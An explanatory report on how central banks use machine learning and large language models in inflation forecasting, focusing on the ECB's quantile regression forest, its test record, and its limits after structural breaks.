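# Risks of relying on AI for monetary policy forecasting and expectations management

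## How central banks use forecasts and expectations, and where AI has entered

A central bank steers inflation mainly by setting a short-term interest rate, the policy rate. It needs forecasts to do this because it sets the rate according to where it expects prices to be a year or two later. Central banks have used machine learning to help with forecasting for about ten years. Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, they have also tried large language models, which can read news and survey answers and help staff write to the public. Central banks use their public statements, forecasts and speeches to influence what people expect of inflation and interest rates, a practice called expectations management. The risk of relying on AI depends a good deal on what it is used for. A tool that flags a typing error in a price survey can do far less harm than one that changes a committee's view of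 next year's inflation.

### From data to decision

On 15 and 16 September 2026, the rate-setting committee of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, voted unanimously to raise the policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4% (Almazora, *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*, 2026). It was the Fed's first increase in three years. Such a vote follows weeks of preparation, and most central banks go through roughly the same steps.

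Staff begin with data on prices, wages, jobs, spending and credit. They correct obvious errors and try to separate lasting movements from noise. Kevin Warsh gave an example in *In Our Time* (2026), a speech delivered within months of becoming Fed chair in May. The Fed's preferred price index had risen 3.7% in twelve months. To see how broad the rise was, Warsh split the index into its 199 components and found that 54% of the goods and services had gone up by more than 3%, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. Warsh concluded that the underlying trend had not meaningfully improved. Another analyst could choose a different threshold or period and reach a slightly more optimistic conclusion.

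Official figures arrive late, and statisticians revise them afterwards. In the meantime, central bank staff produce a nowcast, an estimate of the current state of the economy. When the Fed meets in mid-September, it has no official figure for output in the July to September quarter. Its nowcast combines the data it does have, which include monthly retail sales and factory output and weekly claims for unemployment benefit.

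Staff build the baseline projection from the nowcast. This projection is the path they consider most likely for inflation and growth over the next two or three years. They use time series models, which extend statistical patterns in past data, and semi-structural models, which add some economic theory, such as an equation in which high unemployment slows wage growth. They then use judgement to adjust the result for recent events that the models don't include, such as a tax change that parliament passed last week.

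A single forecast path doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is, so staff also assess the risks around it. They work out what would happen if oil prices jumped or households cut their spending, and some produce a density forecast, which gives a probability to each range of outcomes. A committee would interpret a baseline of 2.5% inflation very differently if the chance of inflation above 4% were one in three rather than one in fifty.

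The committee members read all this and bring their own views. At the Fed, the chair speaks privately with each member before the meeting, a practice Warsh has kept from earlier chairs, according to *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed* (Axios, 2026). The members discuss, vote and announce the result in a short statement. The chair then takes questions from the press, and minutes follow three weeks later. The announcement can move markets even when the rate doesn't change. On 29 July, after a meeting that left the rate unchanged, Warsh was vague about a possible later increase, and stocks and bonds fell, then recovered within days.

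### Why so much hangs on forecasts and expectations

A higher policy rate first slows borrowing and spending, and only later affects prices. ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026) puts the lag at several months, and central banks commonly assume one to two years for the full effect on inflation. A committee that waited for inflation to rise before acting would be too late, and its policy might still be slowing the economy after inflation had fallen. It therefore has to set rates based on the inflation it expects when the change takes effect, so a forecast error leads it to set the wrong rate.

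Inflation expectations matter to central banks because borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the rate on the loan minus the inflation they expect while they repay it. A firm that borrows $100,000 for a year at 4% will owe $104,000. If the firm expects 2% inflation, that repayment is worth about $101,960 in today's money, and the real rate is roughly 2%. If it comes to expect 3% inflation, the repayment is worth about $100,970, and the real rate falls to roughly 1%. Borrowing has become cheaper although the central bank has not changed its rate, so firms borrow and spend more, which pushes prices up further. To bring the real rate back to 2%, the central bank would have to raise rates by a full percentage point, four times the Fed's September move.

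Expectations also affect wages and prices. Workers who expect 5% inflation ask for 5% raises, and firms that expect their costs to climb increase prices in advance. Central banks therefore want expectations to be "anchored", meaning that they stay near the inflation target despite shocks. In August Warsh judged American expectations to be well anchored, but warned that market measures of them "tend to look strong and durable until they don't".

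Long-term rates, such as those on mortgages, depend partly on what investors think the central bank will do over the coming years. A central bank can therefore tighten or loosen credit through words alone, and many have used forward guidance, meaning statements about where the policy rate is likely to go. Warsh dislikes the practice outside a crisis. The Jackson Hole speech described a "hall-of-mirrors problem" in which markets rely on the Fed's guidance while the Fed relies on market prices, so both may miss something new. Warsh also worries that guidance can make it harder to change course, and suggested that guidance given in 2021 might have slowed the Fed's response to high inflation.

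Investors keep guessing about interest rates when the chair gives no hints. In mid-October, while Warsh was refusing to preview the next meeting, futures traders raised the odds of an unchanged rate from about 55% to 86% in two days, according to figures reported by ABC News.

### Machine learning and large language models

Machine learning methods learn patterns from past data instead of following rules written by hand. In a conventional forecasting equation, an economist chooses a few variables that drive inflation and the form of the relationship, and the computer only estimates the weights. A machine learning method can take in hundreds of variables and search for the form as well. A decision tree, one of the simplest methods, sorts past months into groups by questions such as whether energy prices rose by more than 10% and whether unemployment was below 5%. Its forecast for a new month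 is the average inflation that followed the months in the matching group. This picks up effects that appear only past some threshold, which a straight-line equation misses. However, a tree with enough branches fits the past perfectly, including random noise, and then forecasts badly. Forecasters guard against this with out-of-sample tests, which use data that was not used in training. Machine learning overlaps with ordinary statistics, so a survey of "AI" in central banks will count some methods that economists have used for years.

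A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on large amounts of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts its billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The model can then read, classify and write text without new programming for each task. An economist can, for example, have it classify ten thousand newspaper articles by whether they point to rising or falling prices. LLMs are a type of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. An LLM generates a likely answer rather than looking one up, so the answer can be fluent but false. One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first fetches relevant passages from a chosen set of documents and the model bases its answer on them.

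### Where the tools sit in the work

Much of the public evidence comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel organisation owned by the central banks it serves. Its committee on central bank statistics surveyed its members between September and November 2024. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers from 60 jurisdictions and offers advice on governance. The committee's *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* (Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) gives an overview of individual projects.

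Cleaning data is among the uses of AI closest to routine. Statisticians use machine learning to spot outliers, such as a figure in a bank's return that is a thousand times too large. Work on data made up 22% of the uses that respondents reported in the 2024 survey, behind economic modelling and sentiment analysis (32%) and chatbots and other tools for finding or generating information (30%). The 2026 overview also describes a more ambitious use of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy. One agent would flag suspicious values, another would estimate missing ones, and a third would check the estimates before a person approved them. This is an illustration of what agents could do, and the overview reports from experience that they need close human oversight.

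Central banks use LLMs most visibly to analyse text. The Reserve Bank of Australia has tested them on free-text survey answers. Danmarks Nationalbank, the Danish central bank, uses them on job advertisements to track which skills employers want, and the Bank of Korea uses them on press reports about financial markets. The National Bank of Romania has built an index of the tone of financial news with ChatGPT and a more specialised model. In each case the LLM turns words into a number or a category, which economists then use alongside other data. A mistake at this stage can be hard to spot later because the resulting series looks like any other.

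Nowcasting draws on new data sources and new methods. Project Neo, run by the BIS's innovation arm, uses AI to estimate the current state of the Swiss economy from data on retail sales, rail transport and health insurance, which are available sooner than official statistics. BIS researchers have also adapted the transformer, the neural network design behind LLMs, to nowcast and forecast output, inflation and unemployment directly. Both are research projects, and neither replaces any central bank's official projections.

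AI mostly plays a supporting role in the projection itself. The European Central Bank runs a quantile regression forest alongside its main inflation projection. The forest averages many decision trees to produce a density forecast. Staff at Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, the Philippine central bank, found that indicators built from domestic news improved their inflation forecasts. But Araujo and colleagues write in the overview that traditional statistical methods are sometimes the better choice given the cost and risk of newer ones, citing Bank Indonesia's use of standard clustering methods.

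Closer to the policy vote, central banks use AI tools to handle documents. The Deutsche Bundesbank has an internal LLM tool for classifying documents, and some central banks are developing assistants for meeting transcripts and for internal or external communication. When the Bank of Italy tested LLM summaries of its *Economic Bulletin* on readers, those with more education and those who already knew the publication tended to prefer human-written summaries. This result may be somewhat encouraging for a central bank that wants to reach the general public, but the readers who follow it most closely would notice the difference.

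### How common the use is

In the BIS committee's survey, 88% of respondents already used generative AI, mainly to produce text and code, but only about a quarter had several applications in full production. The others had a few in limited use, pilot projects or nothing at all. Respondents expected the largest effects in cyber security, statistics and research, and smaller ones in monetary policy. These answers date from late 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since, but the 2026 overview still describes the use of generative AI as often experimental. Cova's *AI readiness in central banks* (2026), which the committee published on 28 October, also emphasises AI's potential to support a wide range of activities.

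The trade journal Central Banking surveyed economics departments at 31 central banks for its 2026 benchmarks. According to its *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*, most departments now use machine learning or other AI alongside time series and semi-structural models, which remain the usual choice for forecasting. In the *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, respondents rated AI's effect on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023.

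A survey by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum (OMFIF), a think tank, seems to suggest the opposite. More than 60% of respondents said that AI tools did not yet support core operations, according to NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* (2025). The difference arises mostly because OMFIF surveyed reserve managers, the staff who invest a central bank's holdings of foreign currency and gold. Their core operations are building portfolios and controlling risk, and they used AI mainly to summarise data and scan markets. The survey did not cover economists who run machine learning models alongside the official inflation forecast.

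The wording matters too, because a bank whose staff write code with a chatbot can truthfully say both that it "uses generative AI" and that AI supports none of its core operations. The OMFIF report came from a working group of ten central banks, but its percentages must rest on a larger set of respondents, since the same survey gives a figure of 93% for banks that do not invest in digital assets, which is not a possible percentage of ten banks. NDTV's article does not give the number of respondents. For monetary policy, the journal's survey is the most relevant of these, although it covers only 31 departments and the banks that answered may be keener on AI than most.

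### What central bankers hope for

On 16 October 2026, in a public conversation with the head of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, Fed chair Warsh said that AI would "fundamentally change the conduct of monetary policy" by improving forecasts. He said that today "we torture data with old-fashioned models" to find the underlying trend of inflation, but that "not so long from now, it won't be torture". The quotations come from a post on X by the reporter Nick Timiraos, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made* (2026). A Thai account of the same conversation, ThaiPublica's *IMF ชวน “เควิน วอร์ช” ไขโจทย์ AI เปลี่ยนโลก* (2026), confirms that Warsh expects AI to change how central banks conduct policy.

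A monetary policy committee faces two delays, one before it learns what is happening in the economy and another before its decision takes effect. AI can't speed up the response of borrowers and shops, but it might shorten the wait for information. According to Axios, Warsh hopes that real-time information from retailers, banks and other companies will become a better guide to inflation and growth than government surveys, which have delays, sampling errors and revisions. Staff could then track price changes weekly instead of waiting for a monthly index and breaking it down. The Fed has discussed cutting its eight meetings a year to six, partly so that each would have two months of new data to work with. Reliable weekly figures would weaken that reason for meeting less often.

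For now, dozens of Fed employees are experimenting with generative AI in a sandbox, a closed computing environment separate from live systems, while the committee still sets rates from government statistics. Warsh said at Jackson Hole in August that accuracy in forecasting was "still just an aspiration", and that the factors that matter most for policy change over time.

Faster data would also improve the nowcast more than the forecast. The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, cut oil supplies and pushed up prices in many countries, and till receipts from January could not have shown that it was coming. Central banks cannot fully observe the present either. Warsh said in the same speech that a central bank observes activity directly but can only infer what is happening on the supply side. Receipts record what people bought, so a model with every receipt in the country would still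 have to estimate how much more the economy could have produced before prices began to rise.

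## Forecasting inflation with machine learning

The European Central Bank (ECB) has used its quantile regression forest in monetary policy preparation since the end of 2022. Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026) describe how the bank uses it in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, a post on the ECB's blog. Two of the post's four authors helped develop the model.

Most of the ECB's other forecasting models are linear. If a one-point rise in wage growth adds 0.3 points to a linear model's inflation forecast, a two-point rise adds 0.6, whatever the state of the economy. Firms may not behave like that. For example, according to an ECB article on the forest, they may change their prices much faster, and by proportionately more, after a large shock than after a small one. A forest can pick up such a pattern. The BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy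 purposes* (2025) reports that policy institutions make heavy use of random forests, the family this model belongs to, because they are flexible and perform well.

### How the forest produces a range

The inputs are about 60 monthly indicators that ECB staff already follow, plus two past values of inflation. They cover inflation expectations, cost pressures such as wages and commodity prices, economic activity, and financial conditions. The outputs are forecasts of headline inflation, which covers all consumer prices, and core inflation, which leaves out energy and food. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2024), in *Density forecasts of inflation*, set out the procedure, and the *European Economic Review* published the study in 2025. It works like this:

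1. Staff pair the indicators for each past month with the inflation that followed. For a six-month forecast, the indicators for June 2015 go with inflation from June to December 2015. Each forecast horizon has its own forest.
2. The computer draws a random sample of these months with replacement, so some months appear several times and roughly a third don't appear at all.
3. It grows a tree on that sample. At each branch it looks at a random third of the indicators and picks the indicator and threshold that best separate months followed by high inflation from months followed by low inflation. It stops before any final group, called a leaf, has fewer than ten data points.
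4. It repeats this until it has 500 trees. Because the trees use different months and indicators, they make different mistakes, and combining them cancels some of these out.
5. It runs today's indicators through every tree. They land in one leaf of each, together with past months that resembled today in the respects that tree uses.

An ordinary random forest would now average the inflation that followed those months. The quantile version, which the statistician Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2006, keeps all the outcomes and gives each a weight. If today's indicators are *x*, the weight of past month *i* is

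$$w_i(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{i\in L_b(x)\}}{|L_b(x)|}$$

Here *B* is the number of trees, and *L<sub>b</sub>(x)* is the set of past months that fall in the same leaf as today in tree *b*. The term in the numerator is 1 if month *i* is in that leaf and 0 if it isn't. In each tree, the months in today's leaf split one unit of weight equally, and the forest averages these weights over all trees. A month that often shares a leaf with today gets a large weight, especially if the leaves are small.

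The estimated probability that inflation will be *y* or lower is the total weight of the past months after which it was *y* or lower:

$$\hat F(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{y_i\le y\}$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the inflation that followed month *i*, and *n* is the number of past months. A quantile is the lowest *y* at which this probability reaches the chosen level, which is 0.5 for the median and 0.84 for the 84th percentile. Because the forest only reweights past outcomes, it can't forecast inflation higher than any in its data, which is a serious weakness after a structural break.

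### An example with three trees

Suppose there are only six past months, A to F, and two indicators, wage growth and selling price expectations. Selling price expectations are the share of firms that plan to raise prices minus the share that plan to cut them. Today wage growth is 3.4% and selling price expectations are 14.

In tree 1, today falls in the leaf for wage growth between 3% and 4%, along with months D and E. In tree 2, it falls in the leaf for expectations above 10, along with C, D, E and F. In tree 3, it falls in the leaf for wage growth above 2.3% and expectations below 20, along with C and D. Each tree divides the weight equally among the months in that leaf, and the last column averages these weights across the three trees.

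| Past month | Wage growth | Selling price expectations | Inflation that followed | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5% | 4 | 1.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2.0% | 6 | 1.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.6% | 12 | 1.9% | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/12 |
| D | 3.2% | 15 | 2.3% | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| E | 3.6% | 22 | 2.8% | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/12 |
| F | 4.8% | 35 | 4.1% | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/12 |

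The percentiles come from adding up the weights, starting with the lowest outcome. The probability is 3/12 (25%) that inflation is 1.9% or less, 8/12 (67%) that it is 2.3% or less, 11/12 (92%) that it is 2.8% or less, and 100% that it is 4.1% or less. The running total first reaches 16% at an inflation rate of 1.9%, 50% at 2.3% and 84% at 2.8%. The median forecast is therefore 2.3%, and the range from the 16th to the 84th percentile is 1.9% to 2.8%. The mean is a little higher, at about 2.5%, because month F pulls it up.

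### From the range to a risk signal

Suppose staff in this example had a baseline projection of 2.0%. Three quarters of the weight lies on higher outcomes, which suggests upside risk, meaning that inflation is more likely to come in above the projection than below it. ECB staff read the real model the same way. They take a baseline low in the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles, or below it, as a sign of upside risk. A baseline near the top would suggest downside risk. Even if the model's probabilities are correct, inflation should fall outside this range about one time in three.

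Staff also use the forest to help produce the short-term inflation forecast itself, which they update several times a quarter, while the official projections come out once a quarter. Philip Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, presented the forest's results in an October 2024 speech. *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2025) reproduces his chart, which shows the forest's mean and median alongside the staff projections, private forecasts and market prices.

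Arce and colleagues compare the forest's ranges for core inflation in each quarter of 2025 with the official projections. In the second and fourth quarters, the range was mostly or wholly above the projection, and actual inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. In the other two quarters, the projection was closer to the middle of the range and more accurate.

This record is good but very short, with only two warnings, both in the same direction and both right. Guessing would get both right one time in four. If the forest's warnings are right three times out of four, it would take about two dozen of them to distinguish that from guessing with reasonable confidence, or more than a decade at two a year. The quarters aren't independent either, because whatever kept core inflation above the projections in the spring may have done the same in the autumn.

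The misses were also ordinary in size. In the 2002–2022 data that Lenza and colleagues use, the staff's typical error for core inflation three months ahead was 0.22 points. The forest usefully indicated the direction of the misses in 2025, but because they were of normal size, they didn't test whether the forest can warn of a large one.

The comparison also slightly favours the forest. For the first quarter of 2025, the post shows forecasts from 17 October 2024, 29 November 2024 and 28 January 2025, while the official projection used information from around the middle of that span. The last forecast therefore had about two months of extra data. People who work with the model also chose which forecast dates to show on the chart. The record may still be right, but someone outside the team should repeat the exercise with every forecast and a rule, written in advance, for what counts as a warning.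 Arce and colleagues say that the published version of the Lenza study includes a longer real-time test, from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the fourth quarter of 2024. Those nine quarters still cover a single episode, the fall in inflation after the post-pandemic surge.

### Twenty years of test forecasts

A longer record has to come from forecasts that the model would have made in the past. Lenza and colleagues used monthly data from December 1991 to December 2022. They estimated the forest on data up to the end of 2001 and forecast inflation three, six, nine and twelve months ahead. They then added another quarter of data and repeated the process until they reached the end of the sample.

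They compared the forest with three benchmarks: the average of 500 small linear models, each containing inflation and four randomly chosen indicators; the ECB's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters; and the official staff projections. They used two error measures, and lower is better for both. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is roughly the size of a typical miss in percentage points, with extra weight on large misses. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the error of the whole density forecast, and it rises if the range is in the wrong place or needlessly wide. The staff projections had no published density for much of the period, so that comparison uses the forest's median and the RMSE.

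| Months ahead | Core, CRPS: forest / linear models | Core, RMSE: forest / staff | Headline, CRPS: forest / linear models | Headline, RMSE: forest / staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 0.58 / 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.92 / 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.67 | 1.48 / 1.42 |
| 12 | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.82 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.88 | 1.97 / 1.65 |

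For core inflation, the random forest forecasts as well as the linear models or slightly better. For headline inflation, it does about as well up to six months ahead and worse after that. Energy prices probably explain the difference, because they feed into headline inflation in a fairly linear way and can obscure subtler patterns in other prices.

The models' relative accuracy varied over time. The linear models did better on headline inflation during and after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when they picked up the rebound sooner. The forest adapted much faster to the long period of low inflation before the pandemic, and it was more accurate on core inflation over most of the sample. Both had trouble with the surge that followed the pandemic. Lenza and colleagues conclude that the forest should complement the existing models rather than replace them, and these results support that.

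The forest also beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters at predicting average headline inflation for the current calendar year, with a CRPS of 0.18 against the survey's 0.29 in the third quarter. The survey did better one year ahead, with 0.87 against the forest's 0.93.

The forest had an advantage in these comparisons because it used data as revised by the end of the sample, while the staff and the survey's forecasters had only the data available at the time. The effect is probably modest, since the developers note that many of the indicators come out promptly and aren't revised. The staff had a different advantage, because they could allow for a coming VAT increase or the invasion of Ukraine before either showed up in the data.

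The forest's forecasts compare best with the staff's at short horizons, which matter least for setting rates because rate changes affect inflation with a long lag. At twelve months, the longest horizon in the test, the forest's RMSE was about 20% higher than the staff's for both headline and core inflation.

### Tests in other countries

The 2024 version of the study also tested the forest on French data, with a much worse result. One month ahead, its RMSE was 1.67, against 0.24 for forecasts by INSEE, the French statistics institute. Its forecasts were slow to adjust when inflation jumped after the invasion of Ukraine, and they missed the broad decline that began in May 2023. The comparison favored INSEE, which makes its forecasts around the middle of the month using early estimates of energy and food prices. But a central bank would have that information too, so the result suggests that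 it shouldn't replace its staff's short-range forecasts with a forest that lacks it.

The Czech National Bank has built its own version. Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, used 72 indicators, with more weight on foreign prices, the exchange rate and German demand, because the Czech economy is small and open. They trained the forest on data from May 2002 to December 2010, then moved forward a month at a time to September 2025.

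Their main change is to build the point forecast from five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, instead of using the median. Each month an algorithm resets the weights, within limits, to the mixture that would have worked best over the previous twelve months, with recent months counting more. If inflation has repeatedly been at the high end of the forecast range, the point forecast moves up.

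Reweighting the forest's quantiles reduced its errors in forecasting monthly headline inflation three months ahead. The RMSE was 0.669, compared with 0.731 for the median of the same forest and 0.710 for a simple model that uses only inflation's last three values. The standard forest did worse than the simple model at this horizon, so the improvement came from the reweighting. At six months the reweighted forest's RMSE was 0.661, against 0.715 for the best benchmark, and at twelve months it was level with a set of linear models. The improvement over all the benchmarks together was statistically significant at the 5% level only at six months. Blaha and colleagues tried three sets of quantiles and kept the one that did best over the test period, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

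The Czech results for the full density forecast look much like the ECB's. At three months, the forest's CRPS for headline inflation was 0.284, against 0.298 for the linear models. At twelve months, both scored 0.294. The forest also did better on core inflation at horizons up to nine months. In 2021–2023, however, inflation rose above the top of the model's 90% range. The study is not an outside check on the ECB's work. Aleš Michl, governor of the Czech National Bank, co-wrote it, and the paper thanks Michele Lenza for comments.

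The most independent evidence comes from researchers at the University of St. Gallen and ETH Zürich. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) tests a closely related method, the distributional random forest, on inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. This method also forecasts by reweighting past outcomes, but it uses only about 20 indicators and includes more past values of inflation. The US test covers 470 monthly forecasts, starting in 1986.

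One month ahead, this forest's RMSE for the United States was 0.59, against 0.36 for a simple statistical model that extends recent changes in inflation and 0.40 for assuming that inflation would stay where it was. The forest was still less accurate at three months, slightly more accurate than both at six months, and clearly more accurate at twelve, with an RMSE of 1.34 against 1.87 for the simple model. The ECB's forest, by contrast, does best at short horizons. Grob and colleagues think the longer inflation history in their forest explains its success at longer horizons. If so, a forest's strengths depend a good deal on its builders' choices, and a result for one forest doesn't apply to another.

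Grob and colleagues mainly studied calibration, meaning whether events forecast to have a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The forest's ranges for US inflation one month ahead were too wide, so staff projections would seldom fall outside them and the forest would give too few warnings. More complex linear models gave ranges that were too narrow, especially during the financial crisis and the recent inflation surge. The 175 forecasts available for the euro area were too few to judge calibration three or more months ahead. Their calibration test remains valid when rerun every month, so a central bank could use it to notice when a model becomes poorly calibrated.

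ECB researchers are also trying neural networks, which learn by adjusting the weights in layers of simple calculations. *Deep-π* (Montes-Galdón, 2026) estimates the lasting part of American inflation from 122 indicators. In early 2021, when professional forecasters expected inflation of 3% or less, the model's forward-looking estimate was already rising. When re-estimated every month during the surge, the model forecast inflation better than a standard statistical model or an assumption of no change. But Montes-Galdón reconstructed these forecasts knowing that the surge had happened, and the study covers only one country.

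### Is the forest a second opinion?

A second forecast is useful if it doesn't repeat the first one's errors. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the root mean squared error (RMSE) by about 29% if their errors are uncorrelated, but by less than 3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

The forest's forecasts track the ECB staff's closely. Lenza and colleagues call the two sets "very collinear" but note that using annual inflation rates exaggerates the similarity. In a six-month-ahead forecast of the annual rate, half of the price changes have already happened, so any two forecasts will look alike. The researchers therefore measured how far the forest and the staff each departed from the average of the linear models. These gaps had a correlation of about 0.4 at three and six months and 0.3 at nine and twelve. The researchers suggest that staff judgement contains the same kind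 of mild non-linearity that the forest finds in the data.

This may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Both gaps subtract the same linear forecast, so any error peculiar to that forecast appears in both. If all three forecasts followed a common path and each strayed from it independently by a similar amount, the two gaps would have a correlation of about 0.5 without any shared insight. The correlation between the forest's errors and the staff's is more relevant to whether the forest is useful as a second opinion, but the gaps don't measure it.

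The errors are still likely to overlap, because the developers chose the forest's indicators from those that staff already watch. Both the forest and staff will miss a price pressure that none of these indicators picks up. When the forest agrees with the baseline, the committee should be only slightly more confident. When it disagrees, as it did in two quarters of 2025, staff can check which indicators are behind the gap and whether they had a good reason to discount them.

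Staff also use the forest to help produce the short-term forecast that it is supposed to check, so some of its errors may already be in the baseline when they compare the two. If staff move the baseline towards the forest's result, the gap shrinks and the risk signal weakens, whether or not the forest was right. The ECB could limit this by recording the staff's projection before they see the forest's result, and keeping both on file with the outcome. After some years, it would know how often the forest had made the staff's projections better or worse.

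## When the economy changes: forecasts after structural breaks

A forecasting model trained on past data is useful only while the economy keeps behaving much as it did. A structural break is a lasting change in how the economy works, after which relationships learned from earlier data no longer hold. A large shock isn't necessarily a break. If oil prices double and firms pass on the usual share of the extra cost, an existing model may still forecast inflation quite well. If firms start passing on twice the usual share and keep doing so, the link between oil and consumer prices has changed, and the model will keep making errors. These cases are hard to tell apart in the first few months because inflation exceeds the forecast in both.

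### The highest forecast a forest can make

A random forest can't forecast a record high or low, because each of its forecasts is a weighted average of past outcomes. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) illustrates this with corn yields in Iowa. Even if the trend points to a record yield next year, a forest trained on earlier harvests can't forecast a yield above the highest of those years.

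From the early 1990s to 2020, annual euro area inflation was never much above 4%. A random forest trained on those years to forecast inflation a year ahead can't predict a rate above the highest in that period, even if every indicator is at a record. It could not have forecast the 10.6% that inflation reached in October 2022.

Forecasters can raise the limit on a forest's forecasts by changing what it predicts. Suppose inflation is 6% today, the highest rate in the training data is 4%, and the largest rise over any twelve months is 2.5 points. A forest that predicts the inflation rate cannot forecast more than 4%, but one that predicts the twelve-month change can forecast up to 8.5%. Forecasters can also have the forest predict the deviation from a slow-moving trend. If the trend is now 5% and inflation has never been more than 2 points above trend, the limit is 7%.

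A random forest that predicts changes in inflation still has a ceiling on its forecasts, which depends on the starting rate. In December 2020 euro area inflation was −0.3%, and no twelve-month rise in the data had been much larger than 2.5 percentage points. Such a forest could therefore have forecast at most about 2.2% for December 2021, while one that predicted the rate itself could have forecast up to 4%. Actual inflation was 5%. Predicting changes can therefore make forecasts worse at the start of a surge, although it helps once the surge is under way.

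A more thorough remedy combines trees with a model that can forecast values higher than any in its training data. Regression-enhanced forests first fit a linear model, then use a forest to predict what the linear model leaves unexplained. In *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024), the trees choose the coefficients of a forecasting equation instead of the forecast itself. If the trees choose an equation in which next month's inflation is 0.2 plus 0.9 times this month's, and this month's is 8%, the forecast is 7.4%, even if inflation has never been that high before. The drawback is that a straight line fitted to inflation between 0% and 4% may be badly wrong at 8%, while a plain forest avoids absurd forecasts because it stays within the range of its training data.

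The ECB's forest cannot forecast a faster price rise than the fastest in its training data, because Lenza and colleagues train it on the annualised rise in the price index over the forecast horizon, not on the change in inflation. The limit is weaker at short horizons because their tests compare forecasts of annual inflation, and part of the year's price rise is already known. If prices rose 5% in the last six months, and the fastest six-month rise in the training data was 3%, the forecast for annual inflation six months from now can still reach about 8%. At twelve months, none of the year's price rise is known, so the full limit applies.

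The researchers also fit a smooth curve, called a skew-t distribution, to the forest's quantiles before they score its density forecasts. The curve's tails can extend past the highest outcome in the data, so the scored forecast gives some probability to record inflation. The size of that probability depends on the formula for the curve, since the data contain no such months.

The highest inflation rate the random forest can forecast is much higher now than in 2020 because its training data include the surge. At a twelve-month horizon, it can in principle forecast inflation above 10%. It would have the same problem again only if inflation rose above the 2022 peak or fell well below the lowest rates of the past three decades.

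### Old data mislead and new data are scarce

Even a model without a ceiling has to estimate the new relationships from some set of months. Take the simplest case, in which inflation fluctuates around a fixed average and the average suddenly shifts by *d* points. A forecaster estimates the current average from the last *n* months. A share *s* of those months comes from before the break, and each of these is off by *d*, so the estimate is off by *s* times *d*. Random noise with variance *v* adds a further error of *v/n*. The mean squared error of the estimate is

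$$\text{MSE}=s^2d^2+\frac{v}{n}$$

Suppose the average rose by 3 points twelve months ago, the noise has a variance of 1, and the forecaster has 120 months of data. Since 108 of those months came before the break, *s* is 0.9. Using all the data gives a mean squared error of 0.81 × 9 + 1/120, or about 7.3, which is a typical miss of 2.7 points. Using only the last twelve months gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.08, which is a typical miss of 0.3 points.

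| Months used | Error if the average rose 3 points a year ago | Error if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 7.30 | 0.008 |
| Last 24 | 2.29 | 0.042 |
| Last 12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

If there was no break, discarding the old data makes the squared error ten times as large. In this example, the typical error is still small, at 0.3 points rather than 0.1, whereas ignoring a large break produces a much larger error. According to the formula, the two choices do equally well when the shift is about 0.3 points, so the forecaster should keep all 120 months if the shift is smaller than that.

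The example makes discarding data look better than it is. It assumes that the forecaster knows the date of the break and that each month's noise is independent. In practice, a high month tends to follow a high month, so twelve months hold much less information than twelve independent readings. The example also estimates only one number, whereas the ECB's forest looks for patterns among about 60 indicators. Each leaf in that forest must hold at least ten data points, so a tree needs at least twenty to make one split. A forest trained on the last twelve months could not split and would return their average.

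The forest adapts even more slowly at longer forecast horizons, which matter most to the committee. To forecast a year ahead, the forest trains on examples that match each month's indicators with inflation over the following twelve months. A year after a break, at most one of these examples lies entirely in the new conditions, compared with about nine for forecasts three months ahead.

Forecasters often compromise by keeping older data but giving recent months more weight. The best weighting depends on how often breaks happen and how large they are, and the record contains too few breaks to estimate either well.

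### When policy itself changes behaviour

A central bank can also cause a break. In a 1976 essay, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data partly reflect how people expected policymakers to act, so those relationships may change when policy does. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

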